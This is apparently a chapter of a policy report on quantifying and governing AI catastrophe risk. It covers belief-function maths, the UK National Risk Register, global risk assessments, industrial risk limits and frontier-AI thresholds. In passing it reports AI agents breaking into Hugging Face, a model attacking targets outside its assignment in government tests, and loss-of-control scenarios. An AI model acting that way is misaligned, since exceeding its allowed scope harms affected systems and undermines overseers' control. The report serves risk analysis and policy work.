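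The formula for probability can also give strange results. An expert who gives [0.25, 0, 0.75] has modest evidence for a catastrophe, none against it, and a great deal of ignorance. The formula converts this to a probability of 100%, which the expert would surely reject.

### Discounting an expert

An analyst may trust an expert less than the expert does. Suppose the expert's triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies both certainties by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance:

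[0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3] = [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]

Belief is now 0.06 and Plausibility is 0.06 + 0.7 = 0.76. The probability is still 20%, because the discount reduces both certainties by the same proportion.

Lohn compares the expert to a witness in court. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the jury has an 80% Belief in that person's guilt. The other 20% is not evidence of innocence, since an unreliable witness may still be right.

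The analyst's choice of reliability strongly affects Plausibility. Raising it from 30% to 60% would lower Plausibility from 76% to 52%. Distrust can also make a reassuring opinion look alarming. If an expert is certain there will be no catastrophe but the analyst considers them only 30% reliable, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 70%, even though nobody has offered any evidence for it.

### Combining experts who disagree

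In the appendix to his brief, Lohn combines the judgments of two experts. Expert A assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while expert B assigns 20% and 80%. Discounting both experts to 30% reliability gives A the triplet [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and B the triplet [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The analyst then multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

| | B: catastrophe, 0.06 | B: none, 0.24 | B: ignorance, 0.7 |
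|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe, 0.045** | Catastrophe, 0.0027 | Conflict, 0.0108 | Catastrophe, 0.0315 |
| **A: none, 0.255** | Conflict, 0.0153 | None, 0.0612 | None, 0.1785 |
| **A: ignorance, 0.7** | Catastrophe, 0.0420 | None, 0.1680 | Ignorance, 0.4900 |

Where one expert is ignorant, the other's evidence counts. Adding up the cells gives 0.0762 for catastrophe, 0.4077 for no catastrophe, 0.49 for ignorance and 0.0261 for conflict between the experts.

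Dempster's rule, from the statistician Arthur Dempster, discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by their sum, here 1 − 0.0261 = 0.9739, which gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. Yager's rule, from the computer scientist Ronald Yager, adds the conflict to ignorance instead and gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. The results are close because the conflict is small. Belief is about 8% under both rules, which is higher than for either expert alone because the rules treat the two as separate sources of evidence.

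The choice of rule matters much more when the conflict is higher. For example, if a worried expert has [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] and a sceptic has [0.1, 0.8, 0.1], the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65.

| Rule | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | [0.486, 0.486, 0.029] | 49% | 51% |
| Yager's | [0.17, 0.17, 0.66] | 17% | 83% |

When two well-informed experts cannot agree about a catastrophe, Dempster's rule makes it look as if the chance were known to be about even. Yager's rule seems to describe their disagreement better, because its result reflects how little they have established together.

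Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts each have the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] because they read the same article, either rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric average of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to one. The combined Belief would then stay at 20%. Many AI experts read the same papers, so pooling will often be the safer choice.

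Even when the experts' evidence is independent, the combined probability depends on the probabilities they started with. If Lohn's two experts claim no ignorance, Dempster's rule combines their 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate. This is correct if both experts started at 50% and separately found evidence against a catastrophe. If they had started at 1%, both would have found evidence for a catastrophe, and the ordinary rules of probability would give 81%.

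### The paradox of Dempster's rule

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1984. Sentz and Ferson describe his example in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002), a report for Sandia National Laboratories. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so their agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and their conflict is 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, so under the rule the patient certainly has a tumour.

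With AI, one expert might be 99% sure of extinction and another 99% sure that nothing bad will happen, while each gives permanent disempowerment 1%. Dempster's rule would then make disempowerment certain. Yager's rule would instead give it a Belief of 0.01% and assign the remaining 99.99% to ignorance.

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics program, cites a 2005 argument by R. Haenni that the result comes more from how Zadeh described the situation than from the rule. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, which means calling it impossible. If the analyst considers each doctor 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and a tumour only 1%. Multiplying ordinary probabilities has the same weakness, since no later evidence can raise the probability of an outcome once someone has put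 it at zero. The defence is convincing for this example, but it requires analysts to notice the zeros, which is harder with dozens of experts and outcomes.

Lohn accepts that different rules can give strange and conflicting answers, and calls this an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts have had more practice with probabilities, so their triplets might be less accurate. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

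### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief and see no need for a second system. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, claims that probability can do anything the alternatives can, and do it better. He counts belief functions, the theory behind Belief and Plausibility, among those alternatives.

One Bayesian argument is that a choice implies a probability anyway. For someone who wants the lowest average cost, a $10 million safeguard that would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth buying only if the chance of the loss is above 1%. Their choice therefore implies a judgment about whether the chance is above or below 1%. A Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% do not show whether to buy the safeguard, because 1% lies between them.

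Supporters of ranges therefore need a rule for choosing. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several.

| Rule | What it recommends | Safeguard, if the chance is 0.1% to 99.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Choose the option whose worst average result is best | Buy it |
| Maximality | Reject an option only if another is better at every probability in the range | Either choice is permissible |

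Another approach, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) attributes to Smets, converts beliefs into a "pignistic" probability just before a decision. It divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] becomes 0.001 plus half of 0.996, or about 50%, compared with 25% under Lohn's formula. The result also depends on how analysts list the outcomes. Someone in complete ignorance would give catastrophe a probability of one half if the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but two thirds if they are "extinction", "disempowerment" and "neither".

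Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that no rule of this kind is acceptable. In his example, someone is offered two bets on the same claim, one after the other. One bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the other wins $15 if it is false and loses $10 if it is true. Accepting both guarantees a $5 gain, but a cautious person who can say only that the claim's probability is between 10% and 80% could refuse each bet and miss that gain. A government could make a similar mistake if two departments each rejected one of two safety measures that are worthwhile only together.

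One answer to Elga is to judge the bets as a package. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that he has not proved his case, and *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* proposes a theory to meet Elga's challenge.

*Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) discusses critics' complaint that the Bayesian view gives the amount of evidence no role in choice. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black cannot both be less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. Bayesians can call the preference a mistake, and they can also point out that the amount of evidence does affect the choice of whether to investigate before deciding.

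Bayesians are right that someone eventually has to settle on a rule or a number, but an expert can report a range and leave that choice to the official accountable for the decision. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler way to do this, in which the assessor gives a range of probabilities, such as 25% to 50%, and rates the strength of the knowledge behind it.

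### Choosing a policy that works in many futures

Robust decision-making starts from policies instead of probabilities. Analysts test each policy in many scenarios, find the conditions under which it fails, and try to improve it. They prefer a policy that gives acceptable results across the scenarios to one that is best in the scenario they expect. Kutej and Rass omit the method from their main classification because it is less common in everyday risk management, but they consider it valuable when data are scarce and knowledge is very limited.

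Suppose a government wants to protect the electricity grid and considers any total cost above $10 billion unacceptable. The table gives illustrative costs in billions of dollars, such as $1 billion to monitor commercial AI models or $4 billion to strengthen the grid's barriers and store spare equipment.

| Scenario | Monitor commercial models | Strengthen the grid |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds little danger | 1 | 4 |
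| Criminals use downloadable models | 20 | 7 |
| Commercial AI agents attack by themselves | 6 | 8 |

Monitoring is cheaper in two of the three scenarios, but it fails badly when criminals use models that nobody monitors. Strengthening the grid is acceptable in all three and never costs over $3 billion more than monitoring, so it is the more robust policy.

The table also shows that the choice depends mainly on the chance of the scenario with downloadable models. If that chance is above 19%, strengthening the grid is cheaper on average, however the remaining probability is divided. If it is below 13%, monitoring is cheaper. Officials who disagree about everything else can therefore concentrate on whether the chance is above 19% or below 13%. This partly answers the Bayesian objection. The choice still implies a probability, but nobody has to state it precisely.

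Analysts can then try to improve the weaker policy. If spending another $1 billion on spare equipment reduced the damage from downloadable models from $19 billion to $7 billion, monitoring plus spare equipment would cost $2 billion, $9 billion and at most $7 billion in the three scenarios. This policy would also be acceptable in all three, and in two of them it would cost less than strengthening the grid.

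The costs are still estimates, and analysts need to check whether errors in them would change the decision. If monitoring alone left $12 billion of damage from downloadable models instead of $19 billion, the damage would still exceed the limit. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop recommended such sensitivity tests. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the results of several models, as weather forecasters do. Weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have been most accurate, but models of AI catastrophe have no record of accuracy to compare.

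Robust decision-making still requires some judgement of likelihood, because analysts must decide which scenarios to include. If they added one in which a hostile AI seizes the grid and only a ban on advanced AI would keep the cost below $10 billion, neither policy in the table would be acceptable. Analysts are judging that scenario's probability whether they leave it out as too unlikely or insist on keeping it in.

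## How do governments rank AI among national and global risks?

UK officials choose national risk scenarios in the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified study of the most serious dangers the country faces, and publish a version of the results as the National Risk Register. Emergency services, charities and companies that run essential services use the register for planning. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

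### How the UK scores a risk

The government department responsible for each risk in the register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Officials apply the same rule to every risk so that they do not compare the best case for one with the worst case for another, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

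The department then estimates how likely the scenario is to happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks. The period for malicious acts is shorter because these threats can change much more quickly. It also scores the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, which together give a single impact score. Outside experts challenge the results. The table gives the likelihood scale and part of the impact scale from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

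| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials plot each risk's likelihood and impact scores on a matrix. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the same scores as a failure of the drinking water supply. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen. The scenario has a 5–25% chance of occurring over five years, which works out at about 1–5.6% a year.

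The different periods can make comparisons misleading. A cyberattack on a water company also scores 4 for likelihood, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, but that score covers two years. The score therefore means a probability of about 2.5–13% a year, or 12–51% over five years. If both risks were at the same point in the band, the cyberattack would be more than twice as likely as the pandemic in any given year.

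Level 5, the top of the impact scale, covers every event that kills more than 1,000 people. Across the four levels below it, the maximum number of deaths rises about fivefold with each level. If the scale continued in the same steps, an event that killed all of the UK's roughly 69 million people would be at level 11. In the register it would score 5, the same as an accident that killed 1,001. The scores also focus on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. This is reasonable for a national planning document, but the matrix therefore cannot distinguish a global catastrophe from a severe national emergency.

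The register can cover misuse of AI without a separate entry for it. If criminals used an AI model to cut off a region's electricity, as in the outage example, this would count in the register as a cyberattack on electricity infrastructure. Departments estimate the likelihood of a malicious act from the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, so an AI model that made attackers more capable would raise the estimate.

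Readers of the public matrix might not notice the change, because officials group the most sensitive risks and plot only the average for each group. In 2025 they plotted cyberattacks on infrastructure as a single point. Four attacks with impact scores of 5, 3, 2 and 2, for example, would appear as one point with a score of 3.

An AI agent that attacks without instructions is harder to score. Nobody intends the attack, so officials cannot assess it as they would terrorism, and there are too few past cases for them to estimate its frequency as they would for train crashes.

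### How the UK has classified AI

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). The government called it a chronic risk but didn't explain in detail how it could threaten the country, as CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a "chronic risk" to its national security* (2023) noted. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned". He later presented the 2026 edition to Parliament as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister.

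The government defines an acute risk as a distinct event that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that gradually weakens the economy, national security or people's way of life, such as climate change or growing antibiotic resistance. Chronic risks can make acute ones worse, as when resistant bacteria increase deaths in a pandemic. The 2025 register again classed AI as chronic, and listed a rise in misinformation and lower economic competitiveness as examples of its effects. Loss of control over AI was not among the register's 89 risks.

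In July 2025, the UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science assessed chronic risks separately from acute ones. They gave no probabilities because they consider these less useful for problems that last for years and affect many systems at once. Instead, they reviewed the evidence, used workshops to develop possible scenarios, and mapped how 26 chronic risks could affect one another and the acute risks. They did not rank the 26 risks, so the analysis cannot show whether AI is a greater danger than climate change.

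Their chapter on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, job losses, the growing power of a few technology companies and an arms race between states. It links AI to acute risks such as biological attacks and more sophisticated cyberattacks. The officials acknowledge that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but the chapter has no scenario in which people lose control of AI systems.

The officials also advise organisations on holding their own workshops, and some of this advice could discourage discussion of catastrophe. They recommend beginning with an exercise in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable, but they also tell organisers to steer people away from "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will most likely contain both good and bad. A group that followed both instructions might raise an extinction scenario at the start and later drop it as too dystopian.

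In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis replied for the Cabinet Office, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios. He did not say whether the next register would include them, and he gave no likelihoods or impact scores for them.

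The July 2026 edition has 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. The government's guide describes these additions:

- a cyberattack on water infrastructure;
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure;
- other disruption to data infrastructure;
- a "digital resilience failure";
- interference in democracy;
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system;
- accidental damage to the national gas pipelines.

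Defence Online (2026) also reported seven new risks, but its list included a cyberattack on police systems. The new cyberattacks whose scores appear in Infosecurity Magazine are rated "moderate" for impact, with up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

The digital resilience failure is the closest of these to a breakdown spreading through systems that rely on the same AI model. Officials drew on the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. They rated the likelihood of such a failure from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. The ranges are wide because likelihood and impact depend heavily on which systems fail and for how long.

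The guide still describes AI as a chronic risk, one that can speed up cyberattacks and let less skilled attackers carry them out. Departments must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make their acute risks worse. The guide does not include loss of control among the additions it describes or in its list of the most significant risks. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published on the same day, discusses AI in a paragraph about jobs, cyberattacks, fake videos and social trust.

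The government published these documents the day after OpenAI's agents finished breaking into Hugging Face, and two days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. By the end of November, ministers were speaking about AI very differently. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He attributed this view to the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and added that the institute was not certain.

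Part of the evidence was the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found this length was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen to less than five months. These figures measure a hazard, but to place loss of control on the matrix, officials would also have to estimate how likely a particular incident is and how much harm it would do.

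### Assessments of global risk

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, a much longer period than the UK register covers. The agencies must list even very unlikely threats, which UK officials would tend to exclude as extremes. The Act also requires a strategy for protecting civilians after a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

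RAND carried out the assessment for the two agencies in 2024. It covered nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and AI. For each hazard, RAND's researchers considered how it could cause a catastrophe, how the risk was changing and how good the evidence was. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the following decade.

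Scientists can use craters and layers of ash to estimate how often large asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but there is no similar record for AI, and RAND gave no probability of an AI catastrophe. It found that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers worse, destabilise governments and infrastructure, or leave people disempowered. RAND took the possibility of losing control seriously but could not compare it numerically with an asteroid impact.

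The US government has since shown less interest than Britain's in international limits on AI. President Trump has dismissed the need for them. The US counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about $10 million, an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press. The two governments could differ on policy without disagreeing about the risk, because Trump has also made winning the AI race with China a priority.

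Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, covers AI in far more depth than RAND's assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries nominated advisers. Their task was to summarise the evidence for governments, so they did not calculate probabilities or rank AI against other dangers. Bengio and colleagues describe experts as divided about how likely loss of control is, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls it a "hypothesized" risk in its account of the report. A department that wanted to put loss of control on the UK matrix could use the report to write a scenario, but would have to find the likelihood and impact scores elsewhere.

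The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, ranks AI against other risks. Its ranking is based on a survey of more than 1,000 experts and leaders and measures what they worry about. For 2026, they considered conflict over trade and other economic ties the greatest risk, followed by war between states, extreme weather, social polarisation and misinformation, according to IIRSM's *Turbulence ahead* (2026).

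The survey also asks how severe each risk will be over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. The same people answered both questions, so the difference reflects the time period rather than a split between optimists and pessimists. It is hard to tell which outcomes they had in mind, because someone who fears mass unemployment and someone who fears extinction could give the same answer.

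### What a missing entry means

The UK register includes some risks with a very low probability. In 2025 its lowest likelihood band, below 0.2%, contained accidents to large passenger ships and several kinds of industrial explosion. Estimates from people who take AI risk seriously would also fall near the bottom of the scale. The median AI expert in the forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which is just under 0.2% over five years at a constant rate. This would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact on the matrix, so officials could give the risk a low likelihood score and still agree with the expert.

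The short assessment period can exclude a danger that officials consider large. For example, if the chance of an AI catastrophe is zero for the next five years and 2% a year for the following twenty, the risk is zero over five years but 33% over 25 years. In *Climate Change*, Jarvis (2025) answered a question about sudden, irreversible changes in the climate by saying that the register covers events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". He cannot have meant "likely" literally, since most entries have less than a 25% chance, but the time limit applies to slow or distant dangers of every kind.

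Officials say the register leaves out chronic risks to make it more useful to emergency planners. A hospital manager or fire chief can prepare for a flood or power failure next year, whereas chronic risks usually call for new laws, research or gradual changes in policy. It is also unclear how a local fire service should respond if an AI permanently took control of the world.

Officials choose risks for the register that represent the range of possible emergencies, and the government does not claim that the list is complete. They prepare for consequences that many of these risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, so that stockpiles and response teams can help whatever the cause. If an AI agent cut off a hospital's power, the hospital would need the same generators as after a storm.

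This defence is weaker when the cause of an emergency can react to the response. Unlike a storm, an AI agent might break into engineers' computers again while they are restoring power, or move to another data centre. The government would need to decide in advance who can order a data centre to disconnect, how to check that the agent has stopped, and how responders should communicate if they cannot trust their own networks. A plan for an ordinary power failure is unlikely to cover these questions.

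An entry also makes a particular department responsible for planning. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the government coordinates its preparations for a loss of control over AI. The science department's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Kanishka Narayan, 2026), described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for making AI systems safer, but named no coordinating body. By comparison, the government has committed £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres. The sums pay for different things, and laboratories cost far more than research grants, but they show that planning for pandemics is much more developed.

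A government can list a risk and still plan for it poorly. Pandemics were in the register long before Covid-19, but until 2023 officials used a disease similar to influenza as the worst case. They expected a plan for influenza to work reasonably well for other airborne diseases. The government has since widened its planning to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. An entry for loss of control over AI could create the same problem if it led planners to prepare for one imagined incident and neglect others.

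A missing entry is therefore weak evidence of how large officials think a risk is. The government also leaves highly sensitive matters out of the public register or combines them with others. The science department's register shows that officials have considered loss of control, but without its scores nobody outside government can tell whether they consider it a remote possibility or a serious danger.

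The case for leaving a permanent AI takeover out of the register does not apply to every loss of control. For example, an AI agent might spread through rented computers and disrupt hospitals for a week before engineers stopped it. This would fit the register's existing rules because it would have a clear start, could happen within five years and would need an emergency response. Officials could include it without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

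The UK government has since promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI and to consider how organisations should report them, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the promises included no timetable or obligations for AI developers.

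## What level of risk is treated as too high, and who decides?

Regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and chemical plants publish figures for how much risk of a disaster is too much. Most thresholds for AI describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm, and developers usually choose them.

### Limits in older industries

| Field | Event | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
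| US aviation | Catastrophe from one kind of system failure | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| UK major industrial sites | Accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per site per year |
| UK public | Death of a person on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 per person per year |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Under one of these goals, a plant may add no more than 0.1% to the risk that people nearby already face of dying in other accidents. If that risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, the plant may add 1 in 2 million. A limit on the chance of core damage is a more practical guide for engineers. NRC (1997) also proposed a figure of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material, since the plant should contain the material in most cases of core damage.

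The NRC's *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) describes these figures as goals the regulator aims for. They apply to each reactor separately. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1% a year and 33% over 40 years.

When the NRC considered revising the goals, the campaign group Public Citizen said at a public workshop that it feared new goals would become an excuse to relax the rules, and that it doubted the risk assessments behind them. Industry representatives there feared that giving the core damage figure a higher status would create a much stricter standard.

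The aviation figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the chance of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight hour and attributed a tenth of such accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave 1 in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the 1 in 10 million equally among them, which gave 1 in a billion for each. Repeating the last step for a general-purpose AI model would require a list of its possible failures.

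To get an aircraft approved under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), designers must meet the 1-in-a-billion figure and also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability below 1 in a billion is not enough.

The British figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. A risk to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. The upper limit for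 workers is 1 in 1,000 a year.

HSE uses a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, because a disaster can alarm a whole country even when each person's risk is small. It based this limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to residents, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths therefore partly reflects what one government accepted. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for hazardous sites, said that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that are purely of this kind, so the limit has had little legal force.

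### A 50-death limit applied to AI

HSE intended its limit only for major industrial installations, so applying it to AI is an experiment. To meet it, a developer would need to show that its models had less than a 0.02% chance a year of causing an accident or attack that killed 50 people. California's SB 53 happens to use the same number of people, although it also counts serious injuries and property damage.

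In the outage example, the chance of a regional power cut of more than a week was about 1 in 7,100 a year. If it would kill at least 50 people, the risk is within the limit. But adding the maintenance route that the analyst had missed raises the chance to about 1 in 1,600, well above the limit. The developer would therefore have to show that its list of routes was nearly complete and that its figures for the listed routes were sound. It would also need evidence about criminals and grid operators.

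Experience alone could not prove that the yearly chance of such an event is below 1 in 5,000, because an observer would need about 15,000 years without one to be 95% confident. Chemical companies have the same difficulty, but unlike AI developers, they can calculate the risk from the failure rates of valves and tanks.

The result also depends on what counts as one site. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 3.9% a year, almost 200 times HSE's limit. But the limit applies to a single site, while the forecast covers all the AI in the world. About 200 chemical sites that each just met the limit would together carry the same risk. If 20 developers shared the AI risk equally, each would be at about ten times the limit.

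Extending the limit to a global catastrophe sets a standard that no analyst could show AI, or most other technologies, to meet. One common method keeps the product of deaths and yearly probability constant, so an event that killed 800 million people would have to be rarer than 1 in 80 billion a year.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software. Once a model can do it, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

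Laws also use compute thresholds. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure before training ends but is a poor guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using it only to select models for closer examination.

Some researchers prefer risk thresholds in principle, because these address what people care about, but consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They therefore suggest using a risk threshold to help choose a capability threshold. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how different capabilities would lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the point where the risk would become too high.

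The table shows how this could work for the 0.1-point limit. It assumes, for illustration, that criminals attempt five such attacks a year.

| Model available to the attackers | Success per attempt | Chance of an attack succeeding in a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.50% | None |
| Solves moderately hard test tasks | 0.11% | 0.55% | 0.05 points |
| Solves the hardest test tasks | 0.20% | 1.00% | 0.50 points |
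| Solves the hardest tasks, but safeguards block 90% of the help | 0.11% | 0.55% | 0.05 points |

The developer could release the moderately capable model as it is. It would set its capability threshold somewhere below the hardest tasks and require safeguards for models above that threshold. The table also shows how effective the safeguards must be, since blocking half of the help would still leave an increase of 0.25 points.

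Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A company that sets its limit in advance has less opportunity to persuade itself later that a convenient level of risk is acceptable. It can also compare spending on cyber safeguards with spending on biological ones, and replace a safeguard with a better one without changing the limit.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" acknowledges serious objections to setting limits on estimated risk. A company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. General-purpose models have so many uses that their harms and benefits are hard to add up, and somebody has to decide how much harm the benefits justify. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and giving them more influence if estimates improve. It regards regulators as the most legitimate people to set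 the thresholds but encourages companies to experiment in the meantime.

At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", which they could base on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures. According to Murray and colleagues, the frameworks that companies have since published set thresholds for capabilities and not for the risks themselves. Jackson and colleagues argue that terms such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

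### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice asks signatories that develop the most advanced AI to model systemic risks and estimate their size. It doesn't define "state of the art", so two developers could do very different work and both claim to comply.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to define thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish their assessments and planned safeguards. The law specifies how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe but sets no maximum probability, so a developer can comply without showing that its risk is below any particular figure. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how they will address severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

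The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems as an "unacceptable risk", but these bans apply to types of use and don't depend on a calculation of likelihood and severity. Legislators require developers to assess catastrophic risk but let them largely decide how much of it to accept.

### Two decisions in 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own framework. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities. Reaching the threshold therefore led OpenAI to restrict the release but not to stop it.

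OpenAI made the designation itself. The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested an early version of the model with the company's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The test is outside evidence of dangerous behaviour, but it does not show how often the released version would cause harm with its filters on.

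Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and found that it had reached the company's CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. Both thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Deciding whether a model has crossed from one to the other requires judgement. In June, Anthropic wrote that another model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards, but concluded that it was below CB-2.

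Anthropic also made its own finding about Opus 5.5. Ten days before the release, it had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had said it would do the same. Such evaluators could check whether a developer applied its threshold honestly, but the developer would still set the threshold. Neither company's label gives a probability of harm, so nobody can tell from the labels whether Astra or Opus 5.5 is more dangerous.

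### Arguing that a system is safe enough

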